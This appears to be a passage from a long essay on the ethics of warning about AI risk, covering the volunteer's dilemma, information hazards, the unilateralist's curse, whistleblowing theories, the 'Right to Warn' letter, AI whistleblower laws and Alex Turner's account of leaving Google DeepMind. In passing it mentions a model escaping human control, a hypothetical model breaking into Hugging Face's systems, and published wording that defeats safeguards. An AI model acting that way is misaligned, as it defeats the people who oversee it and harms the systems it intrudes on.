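Suppose a warning is worth 1 to each of *n* people and costs the speaker *c*. A person who speaks is sure to end up with 1 − *c*. A person who stays silent gets 1 if anyone else speaks and 0 if nobody does. Let *q* be the chance that any given person stays silent. The silent person then gets 1 − *q*^(*n* − 1) on average. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing her behaviour, speaking and staying silent must pay equally well:

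*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*

The chance that all *n* people stay silent is *q*^*n*, which works out at *c*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If speaking costs a fifth of what each person gains from the warning, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding people makes silence more likely, because each of them relies more on the others. But when the speaker's loss would be a fifth of the benefit, the chance of silence never rises above 20%, and most of the increase comes from the first few extra people. The size of the loss matters more than the number of people. With ten people, cutting the loss from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth reduces the chance of silence from 17% to about 4%. Raising it to four-fifths, perhaps because the speaker would lose her career, increases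 the chance to 78%.

Experiments don't support the prediction about large groups. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, discusses a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, whose subjects heard what they took to be another participant having an epileptic fit. By the figures Guha cites, there was a 99% chance that somebody in a group of five would help. In a later experiment by Axel Franzen, groups of ten or more always produced a volunteer. Guha suggests that some people always assume nobody else will act, and so act themselves, and that a large group is likely to contain one of them. If one person in ten is like this, a group of ten is certain to include one in Guha's model, but a group chosen at random would have none about 35% of the time. Calling for help is also a much smaller sacrifice than criticising an employer, so these results are only mildly reassuring about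 AI.

A better reason for hope is that people who worry about AI usually care about others. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the model to animals that give alarm calls, counting part of each relative's benefit as the caller's own. The same formula works for people who care about each other. If each of the ten people values a benefit to any of the others half as much as a benefit to herself, the chance that nobody speaks drops from 17% to about 2.5%.

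Archetti also points out that taking turns solves the problem. Florida scrub jays do this when they watch for predators. Ten AI researchers in a university department could agree to take monthly turns answering journalists' questions, so that somebody always speaks and each bears only a tenth of the burden.

One person's warning often isn't enough. Many people have already warned about AI, and what the next person adds may depend on how many others join her. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests a way to make joining safer. He invites company employees who are nervous about signing a statement against superintelligence to promise to sign if five or ten of their colleagues do, so that nobody has to go first.

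### How plainly should people speak about AI?

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk about extinction, thinks that people who do speak about AI are often too timid. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest thing they managed was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. (Soares doesn't give the official's name or sex, so "he" is a guess.)

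Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger that actually worries you, which people can do politely. Someone who fears extinction but talks about bioweapons wastes a chance to be understood and may seem to be hiding something. The essay's main evidence is the praise that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky received for their blunt book on the subject. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and people who dislike a book rarely endorse it. The praise shows that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning, but it doesn't show that a milder one would have done worse. In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about extinction were the least likely to move the public to act.

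Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI might kill everyone. After the veto, a friend who helped write the bill concluded that an even milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because someone who expected extinction would not ask for an annual report. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

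Readers raised several objections. One thought officials had become more receptive because AI had improved, regardless of the tone people took with them. Another found it annoying when speakers treat a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners then feel unable to say they disagree. A third said that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. This reader compared such a person to Iranian leftists who rightly wanted to be rid of the Shah but didn't foresee what would replace him.

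#### Should safety researchers take a public stance?

Bagiński and Buteau ask more of insiders. Many people who join frontier companies to work on safety think privately that the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. Bagiński and Buteau want them to say so publicly and press their employers to promise not to punish anyone who does. They would praise insiders who speak out and be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and stay quiet.

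One reason people give for speaking out is that it creates common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. A hundred researchers may each want the race to stop while believing that few of their colleagues agree. A public statement can correct that belief. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi describes this as the aim of a 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. But *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* reports that some safety researchers declined to sign a similar statement even though they agreed with it.

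An insider might reply that she would lose access by speaking out. If she embarrasses the company, it may stop letting her give interviews, and colleagues may stop asking for her advice. Suppose her quiet influence gets one serious fault fixed each year, and 499 people have already said publicly what she would say. In that case, her duty to speak is fairly weak on Lackey's account. But she should check that her influence is real, and that the others have actually spoken rather than waiting for someone else to.

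A researcher might also think a ban is unworkable or harmful, in which case she shouldn't call for one. Outsiders can't tell whether a quiet researcher is hiding her view, disagrees with them, or is worried about her visa, so it seems unfair to suspect everyone who stays quiet.

Misleading people is worse than staying silent. If a safety researcher gives a cheerful interview about her experiments while privately believing that the race to build AI is reckless, listeners will reasonably conclude that the experts have the risks under control. She can decline the interview or add one sentence saying that she wishes the world would go more slowly. If her employer forbids that sentence, declining is more honest than giving the interview without it.

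### What an honest warning contains

People who warn of a danger should say how likely they think it is, because "a serious risk" can mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another. They should also specify the event, the period and any conditions, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040 if governments do nothing new. Giving an estimate also protects their credibility. Even if the 10% figure is right, extinction probably won't happen by 2040, and people who heard only that "AI will kill us" will think the warning was wrong.

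Soares objects when people who believe the danger is large say that it deserves attention even if the chance is tiny. Listeners have learned to distrust that argument because it can justify worrying about almost anything. But someone who does put the chance at 1% should say so, and can add that nobody would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

Listeners also need to know what the estimate is based on. The engineer might have seen a model do something, read about it, heard about it from a colleague, or inferred that a later model probably will do it. These deserve different amounts of trust, and only she knows which applies. She should also mention informed people who disagree. When Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the matter thought the danger was really small, a reader named a well-known critic who, as far as the reader remembered, put the risk at about 1%. Soares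 had allowed for exceptions, but a politician who later met such a critic might wonder what else the speaker had left out.

Someone who gives a warning should also disclose any conflicts of interest. An insider may own shares that would rise if people thought her company's models were very powerful, or fall if the government restricted them. An academic may depend on a foundation that pays for research on AI risk, and an author may have a book to sell. These interests don't make a warning false, but listeners can judge it better if they know about them.

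Finally, the speaker should be clear about what she wants. For example, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for tools that could slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi stresses that preparing such tools is different from using them now. A signatory who lets a journalist report that she demanded an immediate pause has misinformed the public, even if she favors a pause.

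The academic could say all this in a minute of testimony. He might put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2040 at about 10%, and add that colleagues he respects say 2% and 40%. He could explain that his figure rests partly on his experiments with public models and partly on a guess about how fast they will improve. He could also disclose that a foundation worried about AI funds his laboratory, and that he would like the government to require independent testing.

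### Speaking when nobody will listen

Lackey says that a person can fulfil the duty to object even if she knows that nobody will accept what she says, as long as she intends to put her disagreement on record. This explains how an unwelcome objection can fulfil the duty, but a person might still ask why she should object.

In *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Hill argued that someone can have good reason to denounce a serious injustice even when doing so won't help the victims, because protesting dissociates her from the people responsible. This matters if silence would leave her associated with the wrong.

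The Blog of the APA's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025) considers a far more extreme case, the Jewish residents of Nazi ghettos who fought even though they would almost certainly die. It argues that they were justified because so severe a wrong required a response, even one that couldn't prevent it. Ordinary protests can also fail to prevent what they oppose. About 1.5 million people marched in London in 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the war anyway. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023) replies to an essay by Jonathan Parry about the march. Both writers think a protest can be worthwhile even if it changes no policy, but they disagree about why.

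These arguments apply only partly to AI. The Nazis meant to kill, while people at AI companies mostly believe they are doing good, and the wrong they may be doing is imposing a risk. Hill's reason applies most strongly to the engineer, because people can fairly associate her with what her company does. The citizen has much less to dissociate herself from. And if the engineer would lose her only chance of getting a dangerous model fixed by making a symbolic protest, the people the model might harm would surely prefer that she kept that chance.

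It is also hard to know in advance that nobody will listen. Rowland correctly warned about CFCs more than a decade before the discovery of the ozone hole persuaded most governments. A warning that fails today may still give a later official the words or evidence to act on.

### What listeners owe

A warning achieves little unless somebody considers it properly. Joshi and McKenna argue that people have a duty to listen, which includes paying attention and testing what they hear. They draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think people are bad at finding flaws in their own arguments but good at finding them in other people's. If so, the engineer needs colleagues who will challenge her worries, and she should be glad when they do.

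Like Lackey's duty to object, this duty leaves people a lot of freedom. Nobody has to read every essay about AI, and a person has less reason to examine an argument that a hundred others are already examining. The duty is strongest when only one person has received the information. If a manager is the only person to receive the engineer's report about the poison, he can't refuse to read it on the grounds that listening isn't part of his job. Joshi and McKenna imagine a team whose only task is to come up with ideas. If someone comes in to say that the building is on fire, everyone on the team needs to listen, however strictly the company divides up its work.

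The citizen can do more as a listener than she might expect. If her neighbour says that AI is certain to kill everyone, or certain not to, she can ask how he knows. She can also ask her representative whether anyone in the office has read the safety reports.

### When the truth can do harm

Sometimes a person should keep quiet. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, and three of them matter most here:

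- *Data hazards* come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- *Idea hazards* come from a general idea, even without the details. Simply learning that a nuclear bomb is possible helps a country that is thinking of building one.
- *Attention hazards* come from pointing out something that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has a great many methods to choose from, and an expert who names the most dangerous one saves him the search.

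Warnings about AI can create danger in three ways. An academic who publishes the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards also gives it to people who want to misuse the model. An engineer who says that a new training method works surprisingly well tells rival companies where to look, even if she never explains the method. A speech about how powerful superintelligence would be may frighten one listener and make another want to build it first.

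Secrecy has its own dangers, though. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often make people more curious about it. *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it. Companies can also call information hazardous when it is merely embarrassing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone means well, a group can release too much. Suppose 20 people each know how to do something dangerous, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each studies the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

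1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem, which arises whenever any member of a group can act alone, because the most optimistic member then decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

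The 64% figure applies only if the 20 people make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same misleading paper, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them publishes will be closer to 5%. But this would not make them any safer when they were all wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, allow for the fact that others have decided against acting, or let the group or an institution decide. If at least two of the 20 had to independently judge the information safe before it was published, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 26%, and requiring three would lower it to about 8%. Someone who can't safely consult the others can still consider that, if she were the only one of the 20 who wanted to publish, she would most likely have missed something.

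*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is so dangerous, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem is weaker for people who already allow for their own mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block something good. Suppose the same 20 people will publish a sound warning only if all of them agree. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would do harm, there is a 64% chance that the warning never appears. Requiring everyone's consent before anyone speaks therefore replaces the original problem with this one.

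### Warning without giving instructions

People can often warn that a danger exists without explaining how to cause it. If an engineer finds that a model can help someone make a poison, the public needs to know about the danger, how reliable the evidence is, and whether anyone is fixing the problem, but not the recipe or the questions that produced it. The engineer should give those details to the team responsible for repairing the model, who need them to do the work.

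The unilateralist's curse is also a weaker reason against general warnings than against publishing methods. If one of 20 researchers raises a false alarm, the other 19 can answer it, although the public may trust all of them a little less next time. But they can't undo the publication of a working method. Warnings about losing control of AI rarely need any dangerous detail, so information hazards are a poor reason to say nothing about that risk.

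Even a general warning can help misusers find a fault. If the engineer announced today that her company's model gave dangerous answers about poisons in a particular language, some people would try it tonight. She can report the fault privately first and announce it after the company has repaired it. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, and many set a deadline for publication so that the maker can't delay forever.

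The academic has a harder problem if he finds the same fault in a model whose weights are public. A safer version won't replace the copies people have already downloaded, so waiting for a repair won't make the details safe to publish. He can tell the developer and a government testing body exactly what he found, and tell everyone else that, because the weights were released, a fault of this kind can't be fixed in every copy.

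## When must an insider disclose a company's secrets?

Suppose the engineer did report the poison fault privately. She had asked the model 200 questions in one language, and it gave usable instructions in 30 cases. The company released the model anyway. In its public safety report, the company says that the model reliably refuses such requests and leaves out her test. To correct the report, she would have to reveal something the company has told her to keep secret. That would be whistleblowing, which is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger that the organisation has not made public.

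### Promises, loyalty and other people's jobs

Unlike an insider who only gives her opinion of AI, a whistleblower usually breaks a promise, because she agreed to confidentiality when she took the job. Her colleagues may have spoken frankly in front of her because they trusted her to keep quiet. Her disclosure could also give rivals useful information or drive away customers, and people who did nothing wrong could lose their jobs as a result. But The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* points out that staying silent may breach a duty not to harm others.

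A promise to keep a training method secret protects something the company can fairly claim as its own, whereas a promise to hide a danger deprives strangers of a warning without their consent. Loyalty gives the engineer a reason to tell her colleagues before anyone else and to leave their names out of any warning, but it doesn't justify letting somebody be poisoned.

### De George's five conditions

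The best-known account of when to blow the whistle comes from the business ethicist Richard De George. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out the conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The insider has reported the threat to her immediate superior, made her objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
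3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or at least used as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good grounds for thinking that disclosure will probably prevent the harm, and will do so at reasonable cost.

De George argues that whistleblowing is permissible if the first three of his five conditions are met, and obligatory only if all five are. According to Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?*, this "standard theory" is based on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

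The condition about success seems to exempt almost everyone with little influence from the duty to disclose. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that officials would make the company fix the fault, disclosure probably won't prevent the harm, so by this condition she has no duty to disclose.

De George's requirement that disclosure "probably" succeed can't be right in every case. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each year of leading to an attack that kills 100 people, or one expected death a year. A disclosure with a 20% chance of getting it fixed would then save an expected 0.2 lives a year. If disclosing takes one call to a state hotline, the insider should make the call. If it would end her career, she could reasonably hesitate. De George's "reasonable cost" condition leaves room to weigh the burden on her against the expected benefit, but "probably" rules out a duty to disclose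 in both cases because the chance of success is only 20%. It would be better to accept a lower chance of success when the harm is greater or the burden is smaller.

The engineer also needs to be clear about which harm she is trying to prevent. She can't stop an AI catastrophe, but the threat she would reveal is one fault in one model, and companies routinely fix faults.

Success is also hard to predict. Jacob Coxon had little reason to expect that senators would respond to his resignation. But two days after his post, unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that it was the main motive for a safety bill three senators were negotiating, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A bill under negotiation hasn't prevented anything, but an insider who is sure that nobody will act is probably too confident.

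### Davis and the duty to stop taking part

Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory doesn't match what we know about whistleblowers. The theory treats whistleblowing as help that requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer greatly for it. Many of them reveal fraud or deceit that puts no one in physical danger, and they often fail to prevent the harm.

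Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in January 1986. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. He then told the official inquiry what had happened. Many people consider him a model whistleblower, although his testimony came too late to save the crew.

Davis bases the duty to disclose on avoiding complicity. An insider must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes both that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be true, and she must have good grounds for them. The theory does not require that speaking out be likely to work.

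The two theories agree about the engineer in some cases and disagree in others. In the cases below, she has good evidence of a serious danger that the company is wrongly hiding, and she has already tried internal channels.

| The engineer's situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| She trained the model's refusals, and officials will probably act | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| She trained the refusals, but officials probably won't act | May disclose | Must disclose |
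| She saw the results of another team's model, which contains none of her work, and officials will probably act | Must disclose | No duty |
| Her work would go only into the next model, and she resigns before starting it | Must disclose if officials will probably act | No duty |

The last two cases suggest that Davis's theory is incomplete. If the engineer can save lives by passing on a test result, it hardly matters whose model it was. Resigning might keep her from being complicit, but it would not warn the people in danger.

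*On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) defends De George and argues that Davis misunderstands the standard view and misreads cases such as *Challenger*. One could say, for instance, that Boisjoly's testimony might protect the next crew. Kline's main objection is that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers despite the lost jobs and damaged reputations. They presumably do it to prevent harm rather than to help employees avoid complicity.

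This is a good objection to Davis's theory as a basis for law, but it doesn't show that complicity never creates a moral duty. The engineer's refusals help make the company's false report believable, which gives her a reason to correct it that a stranger with the same evidence wouldn't have. An insider can have both reasons.

### Is it ever a duty?

Other work addresses only when whistleblowing is allowed. Delmas (2015) tries to explain what is normally wrong with revealing government secrets without permission, and when it is nonetheless permissible. Leaks such as the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how American governments had misled the public about the Vietnam War, can inform a debate that voters need to have. But someone who leaks state secrets overrides a decision that officials had legal authority to make. A company's secrets aren't backed by that kind of authority unless they concern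 classified work for a government.

Some philosophers treat whistleblowing as a last resort for when an organisation's own procedures are missing or don't work. If they are right, a company that wants fewer leaks should give its staff a better way to raise concerns. Any duty to disclose secrets, like any duty to speak out, is weaker for someone who would risk their job or visa by doing so.

It seems most plausible that an insider sometimes has a duty to disclose a company's secrets, but more often may choose whether to. The duty is clearest when she can prove a specific danger and report it safely to someone with the power to fix it.

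### When there is no secret to reveal

AI cases often differ from the ones these theories were made for, such as a car with a fuel tank that catches fire. There, the company knows about the defect, the public doesn't, and selling the car is plainly wrong.

Much of the conduct that worries insiders is legal. No American law forbids a company to train a system that its own staff consider dangerous. The harm is also mostly a forecast. De George's conditions refer to harm that the product *will* do, and an engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% doesn't believe it will happen. Her evidence might convince an impartial observer that the risk is serious, but it can't show that catastrophe will occur. And the companies have already admitted the danger, so an insider who reveals that her chief executive thinks AI might kill everyone may be repeating what he has said publicly.

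The theories apply much better to narrower secrets, such as a failed test, an unreported accident, a safeguard the company has quietly weakened, or a gap between what it promises and what it does. The engineer's test is one of these, because readers of the safety report will believe something the company has reason to know is false.

A forecast can also become specific enough to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen that one of the company's models would break into Hugging Face's systems, and had warned a government body, it's unclear whether American law would have protected that employee. Most protections for private-sector workers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, which often don't include dangerous tests.

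### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues", and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because many AI risks didn't involve illegal activity.

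They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that a person has already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

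The demand about confidential information drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, accepted that some protection made sense but argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. The signatories had partly anticipated this, saying that people should avoid revealing confidential details unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate. If each employee decides alone, the group faces the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful disclosure becomes more likely because only one person has to misjudge it as justified.

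#### Paying people not to criticise

The demand about criticism came from experience with non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to say anything bad about a company, even if it is true and already public. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign one for life. Sayidali and colleagues report that he refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The company backed down after journalists reported on the terms.

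William Saunders, who also signed the letter, later told a Senate hearing that departing staff couldn't tell anyone they had signed such an agreement, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This secrecy made the agreements worse, because when a former employee says nothing about a company's safety, the public can't tell whether he is satisfied with it or has sold his right to complain.

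A promise that someone makes under threat of losing what she has already earned is less morally binding than one she makes freely when she takes a job, but breaking it could still ruin her financially.

### What the law protects

The laws differ mainly in whom they cover and whether they cover dangers that are legal.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage |
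| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and some contractors | Breaches of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
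| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, plus colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

#### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the high threshold applies only to dangers that don't involve breaking a law. Such a danger must also be of a certain type, such as expert help with a chemical weapon or a model that escapes human control. LawAI worries that insiders will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk could kill 51 people or 49.

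San Francisco Public Press is harsher, saying that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but that definition helps determine which employees the law covers. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger", in the wording that FindLaw reproduces, which can exist before anyone is hurt.

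The newspaper is right that legislators narrowed the law late in the process. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared for their trade secrets and that wider protection would have led more people to abuse it. This is a fair reason to limit what people may publish, but a weaker one for excluding contractors who want to report to the Attorney General in confidence, especially since companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers.

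The engineer may have an easier route under SB 53, which forbids large AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets any employee report a breach. If the poison is dangerous enough to count as a catastrophic risk, she can report that the safety report is misleading without proving that her job is covered. AI cases often lack a hidden wrong for an insider to expose, but the law creates one by making such statements illegal.

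LawAI says that the Attorney General's office has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that the state agency that receives companies' incident reports lacks clear powers to make the companies change anything. If so, an insider's report might not meet De George's condition about success, because the state hasn't given anyone clear power to act on it. A government that wants insiders to have a duty to report should give someone the power to act on their reports.

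Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps in the cases it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so an employee's own lawsuit is a bigger deterrent.

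#### Washington and Brussels

The federal bill would cover more people and more dangers. Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an insider could go to a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back and receive double her lost pay, and she could not waive these rights by contract. AIWI, a group that works to protect AI whistleblowers, says the bill could still leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

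Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee in June 2026. That month two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes around the end of the year. The draft Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would restrict state AI laws for three years. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August.

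The EU directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers as such, but the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, so ignoring a danger can be a breach. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. Under the directive, an insider may tell the public if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time, if the danger is imminent, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. This last condition gives her a right to disclose, whereas De George argues that a poor chance of success removes the duty to do so.

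### Alex Turner's two months inside Google

De George expects an insider to exhaust internal procedures first. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of trying to do so. Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists at the company. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner feared that Google would agree to let the military use its AI for anything lawful.

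He first posted a message on an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues endorsed it. He then organised about 250 staff to petition Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also wrote memos to the legal department and warned senior managers that Google was likely to give in, but they told him not to worry.

In his own time, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body to oversee them, and had legal experts check it. He took it to a lunch with Dean in March. On 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their own staff, who said he wouldn't hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and got no reply.

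Google signed the deal on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked it not to, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* also reports. Turner says the contract's language on weapons and surveillance was all non-binding. He left without another job and published his account in July.

Turner clearly did more than De George asks. But he spent the whole two months in which the decision was still open on internal channels. He avoided journalists because he wanted change from inside and wanted to be fair to people like Dean. That was a reasonable choice, and going public in March might have lost him Dean's help, but it also let the company defeat his proposal just by delaying. De George's wording allows for this problem, since it requires an insider to use only as many procedures as the danger makes reasonable. If a decision is due in eight weeks, she can't reasonably spend all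 eight waiting for a reply.

The internal pressure had some effect. Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and a former official told the *New York Times* that this had added to the Pentagon's doubts about relying on Google. Turner also says that an ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract. In August Dean left to start a company. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" before the departures, but Turner acknowledges that no public evidence connects Dean's exit to the deal.

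Turner revealed fewer secrets than one might expect. The press had already reported the deal, and he left out the text of the petition and what Dean said at lunch. He tells readers they can't verify his characterisations and should weigh them accordingly. Keeping his promises made his account less convincing, and many careful whistleblowers will face the same trade-off. The people he criticises may also have had reasons he never heard.

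SB 53 would probably not have helped Turner, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Under Davis's theory, Turner's position depends on whether his work would have contributed to a serious wrong. He seems to have felt that it would. When Google signed, he writes, "I just couldn't do any more work."

### What the engineer can do now

The engineer should put her concern in writing, attach the test results, and ask for a date by which the company will fix the model and correct its safety report. If she works in California for a large AI company, in a job that SB 53 covers, she can also use the anonymous internal channel that the law requires. The company must then send her monthly updates, and its directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses one of them. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out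 who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few people knew about the test.

She should talk to her own lawyer before she copies any documents, since the company's lawyers represent the company. If nothing has changed by the date, she can go to the Attorney General. She doesn't have to wait that long if someone is likely to be poisoned sooner, because California law doesn't require her to report internally first.

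If the officials can't act either, De George's conditions permit her to tell a journalist that the safety report leaves out a failed test. She can do that without naming the poison or the language. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, so she could lose her job for it.

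## Is there a duty to organise with others?

If the engineer reports the failed test, she may get one fault fixed in one model. But she can't make rival companies test for it, or slow the race that makes all of them reluctant to delay a release. Many people together might be able to. Several philosophers argue that people who can't prevent a harm alone must help to create a group that can. This is called a duty to organise, or a duty to collectivize.

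Suppose a tree has fallen on a cyclist, and five strangers are sitting at a bus stop nearby. It takes four people to lift the tree. No one has a duty to lift it alone, since no one can. It also seems odd to say the group has the duty, because the strangers aren't yet a group that can decide anything. But if all five stay seated, something has plainly gone wrong morally.

Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), thinks each of the five has her own duty to take steps towards lifting the tree together, and to adjust those steps to what the others do. One might shout for help, and another might take hold of a branch. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), thinks people in this position can have a joint duty before they have organised, as long as they can see that acting together is an option. On both views, being unable to lift the tree alone doesn't excuse any of the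 five from doing something.

People who worry about AI have a harder task than the strangers at the bus stop. They don't all know who the others are, they disagree about what to do, and nobody knows how many of them would need to act. For most of them, the duty starts with finding out who else is worried and what those people would be willing to do.

Elizabeth Cripps argues in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013) that people should usually put working for collective action ahead of cutting their own emissions to a fair level. By the same reasoning, a citizen would usually do better to campaign for a collective scheme to reduce AI risks than to give up her chatbot as if such a scheme already existed.

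### Holding back in the meantime

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, pairs the duty to organise with a duty of restraint. She discusses harms, such as climate change and gentrification, that result from many uncoordinated acts and are worse than the sum of the wrongs in the individual acts.

Kahn thinks governments can usually prevent such harm better than individuals can. They can share out the burdens fairly, more people will obey a law than an informal rule, and a law settles which of several workable rules everyone should follow. But governments have often failed to act, and they exist only because people set them up and maintain them. Individuals therefore have a duty to help create or reform an authority that will prevent the harm. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean joining a party, petitioning a minister or starting a new organisation.

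Organising with others can take years. Kahn thinks that if serious harm is close but can still be prevented, people should also avoid the kinds of act that would help cause it, at least most of the time. She builds on Nefsky's view that an act can help cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens.

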